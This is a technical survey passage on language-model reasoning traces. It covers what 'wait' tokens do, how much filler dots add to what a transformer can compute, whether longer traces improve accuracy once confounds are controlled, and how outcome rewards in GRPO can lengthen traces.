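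The names "rethink" and "recall" describe where a "wait" falls relative to the jump more than what it does. A "wait" that interrupts a sound derivation for no reason counts as a rethink if it comes before the jump, and a recall could be a genuine check that found nothing wrong. Identifying the jump also requires knowing the correct answer.

Hwang and colleagues make a more useful comparison between the distilled model, trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000 R1 traces. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the distilled model. But a "wait" in the distilled model was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. s1.1-32B seems to have learned to write the word from its smaller training set, but learned less well when to use it or what to do next.

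Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. They looked for the rise within 384 tokens of each "wait", enough for several steps of a derivation. Writing "wait" may have led the model to the answer, or the model may have been about to reach it anyway.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, draw a sharper contrast between early and late uses. They measure how confidently a model wrote each token relative to the rest of its response:

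normalised log probability = (log probability of the token − average for the response) / standard deviation

In Zeng and colleagues' example, two early "waits", at tokens 54 and 103, scored +0.47 and +0.22. The first led the model to discover that it had misread the problem, and the second introduced a mild correction. Two later ones, at tokens 575 and 1,273, scored −3.87 and −4.13. The researchers describe one as confused hesitation and the other as a return to a step the model had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens.

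The pattern is plausible and agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that rechecks which merely affirm earlier text tend to begin with low-probability words. But the evidence for it is four words from a single trace, which Zeng and colleagues classified by reading them. Position and confidence also change together in the example, so we can't tell from it which of them is associated with usefulness.

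### Taking the word away

Hwang and colleagues tested whether accuracy depends on such words by preventing models from writing them. For the distilled 32B model, they suppressed the five words most associated with wrong answers: "wait", "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if". Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. When they suppressed a similar list that also included "wait" in s1.1-32B, accuracy barely changed, rising from 70.2% to 71.2%.

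These results are weak evidence about "wait" in particular. Ordinary English is hard to write without "in" and "if", so the loss may come from awkward text as much as from missing checks. One of the three benchmarks, AIME 2024, also has only 30 problems, so if the benchmarks count equally, a single AIME problem moves the average by more than a percentage point.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025), Wang, Feng and colleagues banned a list of 17 words. Kou and colleagues summarise the result as a small drop in accuracy for models trained by reinforcement learning, but they also cite another study in which suppressing such words did harm. Accuracy alone can't show whether a drop is small because the model kept checking but used different words, or because its checks weren't contributing much.

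Some evidence suggests that a model can keep checking without writing "wait". Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) banned 35 such expressions, and as Kou and colleagues describe their findings, this need not remove reflection. Lee and colleagues' puzzle model shows how that is possible, since its check is a comparison with the target that needs only a brief label in the text. How often "wait" appears in a trace is therefore weak evidence of how much genuine checking the trace contains. To find out whether banning the word removes any checking, researchers would have to plant errors with the ban in place and count how many the model still repairs.

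## Can extra tokens help when they say nothing?

The puzzle model that Lee and colleagues trained could check a result while writing only a short label. A row of dots between the question and the answer has no content at all. If a model answers more accurately after the dots, the gain must come from computation at the extra positions, because the dots contain no written check or derivation. How much this computation can achieve depends on whether the problem needs many steps in a row or many steps side by side.

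### How many steps in a row a token adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the limit on dots follows from how a transformer passes information between tokens. Suppose it has L layers, and let h(t, l) stand for the numbers that layer l computes at the t-th token. They depend on the numbers one layer below, at the same token and all earlier ones:

h(t, l) = F(h(1, l − 1), h(2, l − 1), …, h(t, l − 1))

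At layer 0, h(t, 0) depends only on the t-th token and its position, so information can reach a later token only by moving up a layer. Every route from the question to the answer starts at layer 0 and ends at layer L, however many tokens lie in between. If each layer counts as one step, the model can carry out at most L steps that each depend on the previous one.

Adding k dots gives every layer k more positions to work at, but the longest chain of dependent steps stays at L.

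Tokens that the model chooses based on its computation allow longer chains of dependent steps than filler tokens such as dots. The top layer determines the next token, which enters the next forward pass at layer 0. A result that took L layers to compute can therefore feed into another L layers. If the model writes T such tokens before its answer, the longest chain has (T + 1) × L steps. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so it can do at most 61 dependent steps after 100 dots, but up to 6,161 after 100 informative tokens.

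Real traces use much less than this maximum because grammar or the preceding words already determine many tokens. Each token also carries only a little information back to the bottom layer. DeepSeek-V3 chooses from about 129,000 tokens, so one choice carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 129,000), while its internal state at a single layer and position has about 7,000 numbers. The model can also use those numbers when it processes later tokens, but only in higher layers.

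The next forward pass can recover a result from a written token if the token varies with the result, even if the token makes no sense to a reader. Even a dot the model generates itself can't carry the result, because the dot is the same whatever the result was.

### A ball under five cups

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and someone swaps cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 3. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap writes 2, 5, 5, 3. Each number depends only on the previous number and the next swap, so even a shallow model could follow a thousand swaps by writing a thousand numbers.

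If a model writes nothing down, the obvious method takes one layer per swap. A faster method is to merge neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, all pairs at once, and then merge the results in the same way. The model can do this without knowing where the ball is. Forty swaps become 20 rearrangements, then 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, which takes six rounds instead of forty. Dots could provide room for these merges. The number of rounds grows so slowly with the number of swaps that 61 layers would in principle be enough for any list that fits in a prompt, though a model may not learn the method.

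Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. One is working out the output of a large logic circuit in which each gate takes its inputs from earlier gates. If the longest chain has 500 gates, a 61-layer model that handles one gate per layer can't reach the end in a single pass, and dots won't help. The model has to write down some of the gates' values.

### What the theorems establish

A class of problems called TC⁰ makes this limit precise. It contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. These are problems that enough workers could solve together in a fixed number of rounds. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers that answer immediately tend to place them inside TC⁰.

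*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much written tokens add to what a transformer can compute. The table gives its results for an input of length n, except for the filler row, which comes from *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025).

| Tokens between question and answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
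| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Any power of n, all filler | Exactly the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n, written by the model | Little more than with none |
| About n, written by the model | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the five cups |
| Any power of n, written by the model | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is some power of n |

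Filler can't take a transformer out of TC⁰. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains that adding polynomially many dots makes the circuit wider, but its size stays polynomial in the input length and the number of layers doesn't change.

The weak result for about log n written tokens is more surprising, but *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for it. If a trace has ten tokens and each is 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible traces. A wide circuit can try them all at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. Parallel work can therefore replace a short trace, but as the trace grows, there are soon too many possible traces to try.

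Li and colleagues also prove that a transformer with T written tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates. The model writes the gates' values in order. For each gate, attention fetches its two input values and the rest of the layer combines them. The model then writes the result back into the input, a crucial step that, in their words, resets its "depth" to 0.

These theorems depend on some assumptions. It is a standard conjecture that the five-cup problem lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. (With four cups or fewer, an algebraic method solves the problem in a fixed number of layers.) The proofs that written steps help use weights chosen by hand, and Merrill and Sabharwal's proof also requires an idealised form of attention and a small change to the architecture. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The limits also apply as inputs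 grow without bound, so they can't be used to predict the length at which a particular model will fail.

Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on several such problems, including the composition of many rearrangements of five items. One group of models learned only the final answer. A second group also learned to predict each partial result during training, but never received those results as input. A third group wrote out the partial results. Only the third group solved the rearrangement problem well, while the others mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five items. The second group had trained on the same partial results, so the third group's advantage came from feeding them back and not just from richer training data.

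The test was somewhat artificial, because the researchers gave the writing models the correct results so far and scored them on whether they predicted every next result correctly. Still, the findings agree with the theory. On sums modulo 7, which a model can compute in parallel, shallow models with the extra training signal did reasonably well without writing.

### Learning to use dots

Early tests on real language models found no benefit from filler tokens such as dots. Lanham and colleagues reported this in 2023, and Pfau and colleagues cite similar findings for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. Those models might have been unable in principle to use filler, or they might never have learned how.

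Pfau and colleagues showed that learning was at least part of the problem. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million weights to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, where each item is a short row of digits and the sums are modulo 10. The number of triples grows with the cube of the list's length, but the work divides neatly:

1. At each dot, the model adds up one pair of items.
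2. One layer higher, it looks for a third item that brings the sum to zero.
3. At the answer, it looks back over the dots to see whether any of them found a match.

The computation at each dot doesn't depend on the result at any other dot. With lists of 12 items, models trained with dots reached 100% accuracy. Models trained without them reached 66%, which is close to chance, despite five times as many passes through the training data. On an easier task about pairs, accuracy was 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with dots and 95.1% with written steps.

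To get these results, Pfau and colleagues had to mix the dot examples with worked solutions that listed the sum of every pair. When they trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 items, the same as without filler. Mixing in solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either. Most human reasoning in training data has that serial form, so ordinary language models seemed unlikely to learn to use filler.

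### Large models that use dots without training

Larger models can benefit from filler without being trained to use it. Ryan Greenblatt reported this for several recent commercial models in posts from 2025 and 2026. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts his finding that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that need three lookups in a row rose from 18% to 34% when 300 counting tokens came before its answer.

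Brauer and colleagues repeated the test on models whose internal states they could inspect. They told each model to answer immediately, showed it five examples and placed filler (dots, numbers in order or letters of the alphabet) after the question. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures with filler are for the lengths the researchers highlight, which may slightly overstate the smaller gains.

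| Task | Model | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 |
| Name a letter in a recalled word | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Name a letter in a recalled word | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
| Solve a system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Solve an easier system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |

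The gains on the equations are too large to be due to chance, with 800 problems and a significant improvement at every filler length. DeepSeek V3's gain on two-fact questions is a small net effect of changes in both directions. With counting filler, 135 of the 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right, and the researchers' significance test implies that roughly 80 changed from right to wrong. Filler doesn't always help, since Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

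Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also benefited from filler when the researchers gave it an empty reasoning trace. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on questions involving two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations. When told to write the filler itself, it did so as instructed 71% of the time. In those cases, it solved 39.2% of the equations after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25, compared with 28.7% without filler.

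The equations can be reconciled with the depth argument, even though each value depends on the one before, because they take few steps. In one problem, *bec* is 50, *cad* is 2 × *bec* − 21, and the question asks for 2 × *cad* − 29. The model has to go through 100, 79 and 158 to reach 129, and these four steps fit easily into 61 layers. Without filler, the model probably has too few positions to do the calculation. A position in a transformer can't use information from later tokens, so the model can work on the question only at the few tokens that follow it. Dots add more of these positions. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is consistent with this explanation.

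### What the models compute at the dots

To see what happened at the dots, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens. This technique passes the internal state from a middle layer directly through the model's output stage, to show which token the model would predict from it. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first fact appeared at early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the upper layers just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, both facts usually still appeared but the sum was missing, so the error was usually in the addition.

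On the equations, the middle value (79 in the example) was among the two strongest number readings in 82% of the problems that DeepSeek V3 solved. The order of the values also fits the depth argument. With dots, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as they did without dots, but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that they made this comparison by eye and on a single task.

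The researchers also transplanted internal states between questions, because a value they can read from those states isn't necessarily one the model uses. They ran the model on two questions that added the same number to different facts, then replaced the stored states at the second question's dots with those from the first and changed nothing else. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. On equations, the first question's answer rose from 236th to 15th. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases but switched to the first question's answer in only 6%.

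In another test with two facts, 93% of the effect came from 12 of the 53 filler positions, the same ones where the lens had shown the fact. The transplants are good evidence that the model relies on what it computes at the filler positions. The low rate of complete switches suggests that it also gets information directly from the question.

The logit lens readings show the model recalling or calculating values and then combining them. None of the readings looks like a check, but the logit lens shows only what corresponds to a token, such as a number or a name, so it would probably miss a silent comparison between two results.

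### "Let me think," repeated

Filler can also help a model recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions, most of which need a single fact and no derivation. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's usual reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer again. With the repeated phrase, it got 26.2% of SimpleQA-Verified and 55.4% of EntityQuestions right, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% with reasoning off. Each test has 1,000 questions.

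One weakness of the comparison is that Gemini, which can run with reasoning on or off, may answer better with it on simply because its developers trained it more in that mode. The researchers therefore added a control in which reasoning was on but the trace contained "Let me think." only once. This trace and the repeated one both lack content and use the same mode, so they differ only in length. Gemini did consistently better with the repeated phrase, which is strong evidence that it used the extra token positions.

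More filler didn't always help. Gekhman and colleagues varied its length and measured the benefit with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. They combined the results for k from 1 to 100 into one score:

Ω = Σ k × (pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / pass@k without, divided by Σ k

The score gives more weight to larger values of k, with about three-quarters of the weight on k above 50, so it mostly reflects whether the model can find the answer at all in many attempts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the score rose until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily up to 16,384. Filler did not do as well as a real trace at any length.

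When the model gives a single answer, filler may come closer to matching ordinary reasoning than this suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Gekhman and colleagues report accuracy with ordinary traces of 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If these figures are comparable with the others, the repeated phrase provided about three-quarters of the gain from reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified and seven-eighths on EntityQuestions. The content of the trace would then matter most for answers that the model rarely finds.

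Much of that content is related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers extracted such facts from each trace, removed any that stated the answer, and gave the model the remaining list in place of the trace. The lists did much better than meaningless text of similar length and recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. On EntityQuestions, they matched full traces with far fewer tokens. The lists helped even when reasoning was off.

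Some of this benefit may come from hints. The filter removed statements that linked the answer to the question but left other mentions of the answer in the list. A name that already appears in the text is easier to produce. The comparison still shows that the model gains from the content it recalls, not only from the extra tokens.

Recalling false facts can also reduce accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to verify the facts in 100 traces per question. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of traces with only correct facts led to the right answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. Part of this gap arises because models recall more false facts and give more wrong answers on hard questions, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. Choosing only traces with verified facts would have raised accuracy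 from 56.9% to 59.8%. This gain comes from checking, but the check used outside information that the model didn't have while reasoning.

### How much of this applies to long mathematical traces

Filler tokens probably explain little of the gain from very long mathematical reasoning. Their benefit levelled off within a few hundred tokens on Brauer and colleagues' one-fact task and peaked at about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA-Verified. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept improving on hard competition problems when its responses were already tens of thousands of tokens long.

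The filler experiments also had a different baseline from long reasoning. Without the filler, the model wrote nothing before its answer, so 100 dots multiplied the number of positions at which it could process the whole question. For a model that has already written 10,000 tokens, 100 more add only 1%. If a problem requires more dependent steps than the model has layers, extra tokens can help only if they carry information. Blocking s1's end-of-thinking token without inserting a word in its place didn't help either, although the text that followed was the model's own and not filler.

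Ordinary words may also help as dots do, by giving the model room for computation it doesn't write down. While a model writes "let me double-check that", it could be recalling a theorem or preparing its next step, and the phrase would then help without checking anything. These experiments didn't measure how often this happens in a normal trace. Brauer and colleagues suppressed Kimi K2.5's written reasoning, so their tests leave open what such a model computes silently when it is free to write. A first step would be to replace individual empty phrases in a trace with dots and compare the result with deleting them.

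### Is the reasoning in the text at all?

The values that Brauer and colleagues found at the dots are a clear case of reasoning that doesn't appear in the text. Wang goes further and argues that researchers should assume by default that reasoning happens in a model's internal states, not in its written trace. Wang bases this on studies in which internal states indicated the answer before the text did, or in which changing those states improved reasoning without any written steps.

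Wang also compared the text and the internal states directly. On grade-school arithmetic, preserving selected internal states and corrupting the text worked better than preserving the text and disabling the states, by 4.9 points. When the task required the model to follow a written retrieval plan, preserving the text worked better, by 1.9 points. These results come from the same experiments, whose outcomes all matched the paper's forecasts, so they also need replication. Wang presents the position as a working assumption that would lose support if changes to the text repeatedly had stronger effects than matched changes to internal states.

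The position fits short problems best. A model can do four steps of algebra within one forward pass, so writing them out may add little. On a problem with thousands of dependent steps, a standard transformer can't do everything internally, because each chain of internal results ends after L layers unless the model writes something down. The model still computes each step in its internal states, but the text carries results from one stretch of computation to the next. Changing an intermediate result in the text should then change what follows.

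Filler dots add no serial steps, so the gains from them support parallel computation. Wang wrongly cites those gains as the most direct evidence for an explanation based on "generic serial compute".

The dependence on text comes from the standard design, and other designs can avoid it. Some experimental models feed an internal state back into the first layer in place of a word, and others run the same layers several times. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves, assuming standard conjectures, that a transformer with filler tokens can solve larger classes of problems if it repeats its layers more times as the input grows. Such a model could carry out a long serial computation while writing only dots.

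## Does length help when the reasoning is otherwise the same?

Researchers can isolate the effect of length by adding filler, or by keeping the reasoning the same and varying how many words the model uses to express it. If the longer version does better, extra reasoning steps can't be the reason, because both versions contain the same steps. Simply comparing a model's long and short traces doesn't isolate length, because they usually differ in many other ways.

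### Why long traces look worse

Models write more on hard problems. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, a comparison of token budgets, Zhou and colleagues also let a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 stop on its own on 560 AIME and MATH-500 problems. Accuracy tended to be lower for longer traces, but 78% of the traces longer than 8,000 tokens came from the two hardest levels of MATH-500. Hard problems would produce both long traces and wrong answers even if the extra tokens did no harm.

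The same confound can bend a curve of accuracy against length. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give a simple illustration. Four traces are still running, and three of them would give the right answer if stopped now. Two of those three then finish. Accuracy among the traces still running falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. For two lengths T and T′, with T′ the longer, they split the change in accuracy among unfinished traces into two parts:

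answer change = accuracy at T′ − accuracy at T, both for the traces still running at T′

selection = accuracy at T of the traces still running at T′ − accuracy at T of all traces still running at T

On MATH-500, accuracy among the unfinished traces of a 1.5B distilled model fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Changes in which traces remained unfinished lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, while changes in the answers of those still running raised it by 8.5. For a 7B model, the two effects were −24.4 and +20.0 points. The answers may have improved because many of these traces had yet to finish their derivations.

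Natural continuation sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Zhou, Rong and Lin took 379 points at which the 1.5B model already had the right answer and sampled four new continuations from each. Of these continuations, 3.6% ended with a wrong answer, and most of those came from a few problems.

Comparing traces for the same question controls for differences between questions, but not for differences in how each attempt goes. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten models and measured length and accuracy relative to the average for that question. In most of the models, shorter traces were still more often right. As with s1-32B's short and long traces, a trace may be longer because that attempt took a wrong turn.

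Length matters most on questions that a model solves only some of the time, according to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026). On these questions, accuracy was highest when a trace was about as long as the average correct trace, or slightly shorter, and lower for traces longer or shorter than that. Length made little difference on easy questions and on the hardest ones.

### Pairs of traces with the same plan

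Wang and Reid tried to hold the attempt fixed as well as the question. In the raw data for Qwen3-4B with thinking switched on, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. To find out how much of this came from length itself, they built pairs of traces in the following way:

1. They sampled many traces per question from each of 25 models, with some randomness.
2. They looked for pairs in which one trace had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.
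3. They replaced the numbers with placeholders and asked another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, whether the two traces followed the same plan.
4. They subtracted the accuracy of the shorter traces from that of the longer ones.

The model wrote all of these traces itself, and nobody rewrote or extended them. Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer can move the result away from zero. Claude Opus 4.8 judged all such pairs on MATH-500 a second time, along with a sample of the others. The table gives the advantage of the longer trace in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

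| Models | Qwen as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by DeepSeek | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The independently trained models, which include Qwen3, Magistral and GPT-OSS, got about one more answer in 200 wrong with the longer trace. Most of the apparent harm from length had therefore disappeared, but the extra length didn't help these models either. The distilled models did slightly better with the longer trace. Other developers' models with the same base, teacher and training recipe did not, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to a peculiarity of DeepSeek's released weights. On GSM8K, where they tested about half the models, the longer trace improved the score of an 8B distilled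 model by 4.6 points and that of Mistral-7B, which has no reasoning training, by 7.9 points.

Changing the judge made the contrast between the distilled and the independent models sharper, but it also moved the estimate for models without reasoning training from slightly positive to clearly negative. Wang and Reid are therefore only partly right that the change just sharpens the result.

Strong models also have little room to improve on MATH-500, where Kang and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B at 97.4%. A near-zero result there is weak evidence about competition problems that a model usually fails, the kind on which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained most from extra effort.

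### What the extra text contained

To see what the extra tokens were used for, Wang and Reid gave a language model the text that each longer trace had and its shorter partner lacked. The model wasn't told which trace was right. It marked whether the text restated or elaborated earlier material, checked a result, substituted a value back into the problem, and so on. Wang and Reid then compared the pairs in which the longer trace was right with those in which the shorter one was.

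Restating and elaborating were no more common in wins than in losses in any model family, whichever of the two labellers was used. Checking was more common in wins for both the distilled and the independently trained models. Substituting values back was also more common in the distilled models' wins. Two word-count analyses, which used no language model, gave results in the same direction.

This is some of the best evidence from natural traces that checking helps more than repetition, but it is correlational. A model with the right answer can substitute it back into the equation, confirm that it works and stop. A model with a wrong answer would find a mismatch and might change its approach, and the pair would then no longer count as having the same plan. Successful checks would therefore be more common in correct traces even if they never corrected an error.

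The independently trained models checked more often in the pairs they won, yet they won about as many pairs as they lost. Either the checks helped and some of the other extra text did harm, or the checks accompanied right answers without causing them. Deleting the check from a winning trace and letting the model continue from there would help distinguish these explanations.

### What a fixed plan leaves out

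A model partly chooses its plan while it writes, so holding the plan fixed removes some of the effects of writing more. Suppose a short trace follows a bad approach to a wrong answer, while a long one starts the same way but switches to a better approach after finding a problem. A judge should label their plans as different, which excludes the pair from the comparison. Pairs in which the longer trace only corrects an arithmetic slip can stay in, because the judge sees placeholders instead of numbers. The near-zero result therefore applies to writing more within one approach, and doesn't cover changes of approach, which are probably the corrections that help most.

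Comparing traces that share a plan also misses some of the harm of extra length, because few such pairs will contain abandoned approaches. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned approaches. The share of such steps predicted wrong answers more consistently than either length or the share of text spent on review. They then took traces that had ended in wrong answers, deleted an abandoned approach and let the model continue from that point. Deleting the last abandoned approach raised DeepSeek-R1's chance of a right answer from 9.7% to 23.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 16.5% to 27.3%. Because every trace had failed, the deleted passages were more likely than usual to be misleading, and the same edit might do much less for traces that recovered and reached a right answer. Still, a failed approach seems to keep influencing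 a model's reasoning after the model abandons it.

The design also depends on two language models agreeing about what counts as the same plan, and their agreement means less if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err together when choosing the better of two responses. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, they estimate the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence as

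n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an error correlation of 0.56, so two of them would be worth about 1.3 independent judges. The correlation between leading commercial models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, so one of each would be worth about 1.9. The loss can be severe in larger panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges are worth 2.18 independent ones.

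Pairing Qwen with Claude was sensible by this measure, though Qwen3-Next-80B is much larger than the open-weight judges in that comparison, and matching plans is a different task from picking a better response. Shared mistakes would distort the result only if they led the judges to reject more pairs in which the longer trace was right than pairs in which it was wrong, or the reverse. Human labels on a few hundred of the mixed pairs would show whether this happened.

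### Rewriting a solution at greater length

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid controlled the content more tightly. They took traces from four models on eight benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each trace twice, once concisely and once wordily. A concise version might read "6 + 8 = 14", while the wordy one would explain that someone with six toys gets eight more and has fourteen. They checked that each rewrite kept the same calculations in the same order. Then they hid the numbers, showed the model the question and the rewrite, and asked for the answer immediately.

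The wordy versions typically raised accuracy by one to four points when a language model judged whether the rewrites were equivalent. The paper reports that 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark favoured wordiness, but it counts a combination if the result was positive under either of two equivalence tests. Because 20 combinations had both tests, about 21 of the 32 would count even if each result were an independent coin flip. With the language model as the only judge, 20 of the 32 favoured wordiness.

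Individual results varied widely around the typical figure. Wordiness raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy by 27.6 points on a letter-joining task and lowered Qwen3-30B's by 20.6 points on a coin-flip tracking task. The results also depended on the equivalence test. On GSM8K, wordiness raised accuracy by 2.1 to 6.9 points under an algorithmic test, but changed it by −1.9 to +2.7 points under a language-model judge. The algorithm rejected more of the wordy rewrites than the judge did, so the two ranges are based on different selections of texts.

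When Wang and Reid hid the numbers more aggressively, the wordy versions' advantage grew by a median factor of 3.24 on four arithmetic benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B on one set of word problems, it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. They conclude that the benefit comes from the prose, not the numbers. But hiding numbers removes more information from the shorter version. "6 + 8 = 14" becomes a row of placeholders, while the model can still learn from the wordy version that someone had some toys and got more. The two versions no longer contain the same information, so the larger gap doesn't show how much wordiness helps when the content is equal. The paper also describes both treatments as replacing every number, so it is unclear what else the harsher one removed.

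According to the paper's abstract, filler of matched length "recovers none of it", meaning this larger effect, but the filler test was a separate experiment with the numbers visible. Wang and Reid had a model rewrite correct GSM8K solutions at several lengths. They then padded the shortest version, which was about 19 words long, to an average of 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The unpadded version closest to that length had 139 words, and the longest had 285.

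In all six models, the version with real reasoning was 2 to 25 points more accurate than the padded version of similar length. Compared with the shortest version, padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Mistral-7B gained the most from padding, about a sixth of what it gained from the 139-word version. Filler had a larger effect on questions where a model otherwise wrote nothing before its answer.

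Most of the accuracy gain came from the short solution. Compared with answering directly, the 19-word version raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points, depending on the model. Lengthening it to 285 words added 33 points for Mistral-7B, which had reached 48% with the short version, but only 2 for Qwen3-30B, which had reached 97%. In a further test, Wang and Reid compressed a model's own traces from about 300 words to 27 and detected no loss of accuracy, though with 300 examples they could have missed a loss of a few points.

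Unlike the natural pairs, all these rewrites are text that the model would not have produced, which is a weakness. In a pilot, a test based on the model's own probabilities rejected the first token of each of the 335 wordy rewrites. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting text a model would not have produced had small and unstable effects on its decisions, though the pattern may differ in mathematics. The rewriting experiment also reveals little about checking, because both versions must contain the same steps and values, and a check that changed anything would make them unequal.

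### Switching reasoning on and raising its limit

When models write their own traces, accuracy also rises most between no reasoning and a little, with smaller gains after that. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) tested commercial models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions with reasoning switched off and with two limits on reasoning tokens. According to the logs, the two models in the table produced no reasoning tokens when reasoning was off. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

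| Model | Off | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.20 | 73.37 | 73.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.11 | 68.11 | 70.22 |

GPT-5.4 gained 12.74 points going from no reasoning to the higher limit, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.10. Across four model families, raising the limit eightfold added between 0.48 and 2.10 points. Preet and colleagues conclude that switching reasoning on is what matters and that a larger budget adds little. This describes GPT-5.4 well, but Claude's whole improvement came from raising the limit. At the lower limit, Claude used an average of 406 reasoning tokens per question and gained nothing.

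The models' reasoning also grew much less than the eightfold increase in their token limit. At the higher limit, they used an average of 590 to 1,611 tokens per question, or only 7–20% of the limit. That was 342 to 788 tokens more than at the lower limit. Because most of the limit went unused, the small gains don't show that longer reasoning would fail to help.

Preet and colleagues also varied the prompt for eight models running without a reasoning mode. Asking these models to think step by step raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Repeating the question, which lengthens the input without adding content, lowered accuracy by about one point. The step-by-step request made no measurable difference in four models that reasoned by default.

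The questions may explain why the models stopped so early. Only 30 of the roughly 4,300 came from AIME, and many of the rest test medical or scientific knowledge, where a longer derivation can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. The researchers also took only one answer per question, so the gains of about half a point for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 could be noise.

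## What does a model learn when length is rewarded?

Training also changes how much a model writes, sometimes by accident. Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), goes through these steps:

1. The model writes several traces, often eight, for the same question.
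2. A program gives each trace a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the trace's advantage.
4. The training step makes every token more probable in traces with a positive advantage and less probable in traces with a negative one.

If two of eight traces are correct, each correct trace has an advantage of about +1.73, and each incorrect trace has an advantage of about −0.58.

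### Growth without any payment for length

The reward doesn't include length, but traces may still grow. If longer traces are more often right, they get positive advantages more often, and the model learns to write more. This growth is useful whether the extra tokens contain checks, intermediate results or second attempts. The reward doesn't distinguish between these, because every token in a trace gets the same advantage. Padding in a correct trace therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

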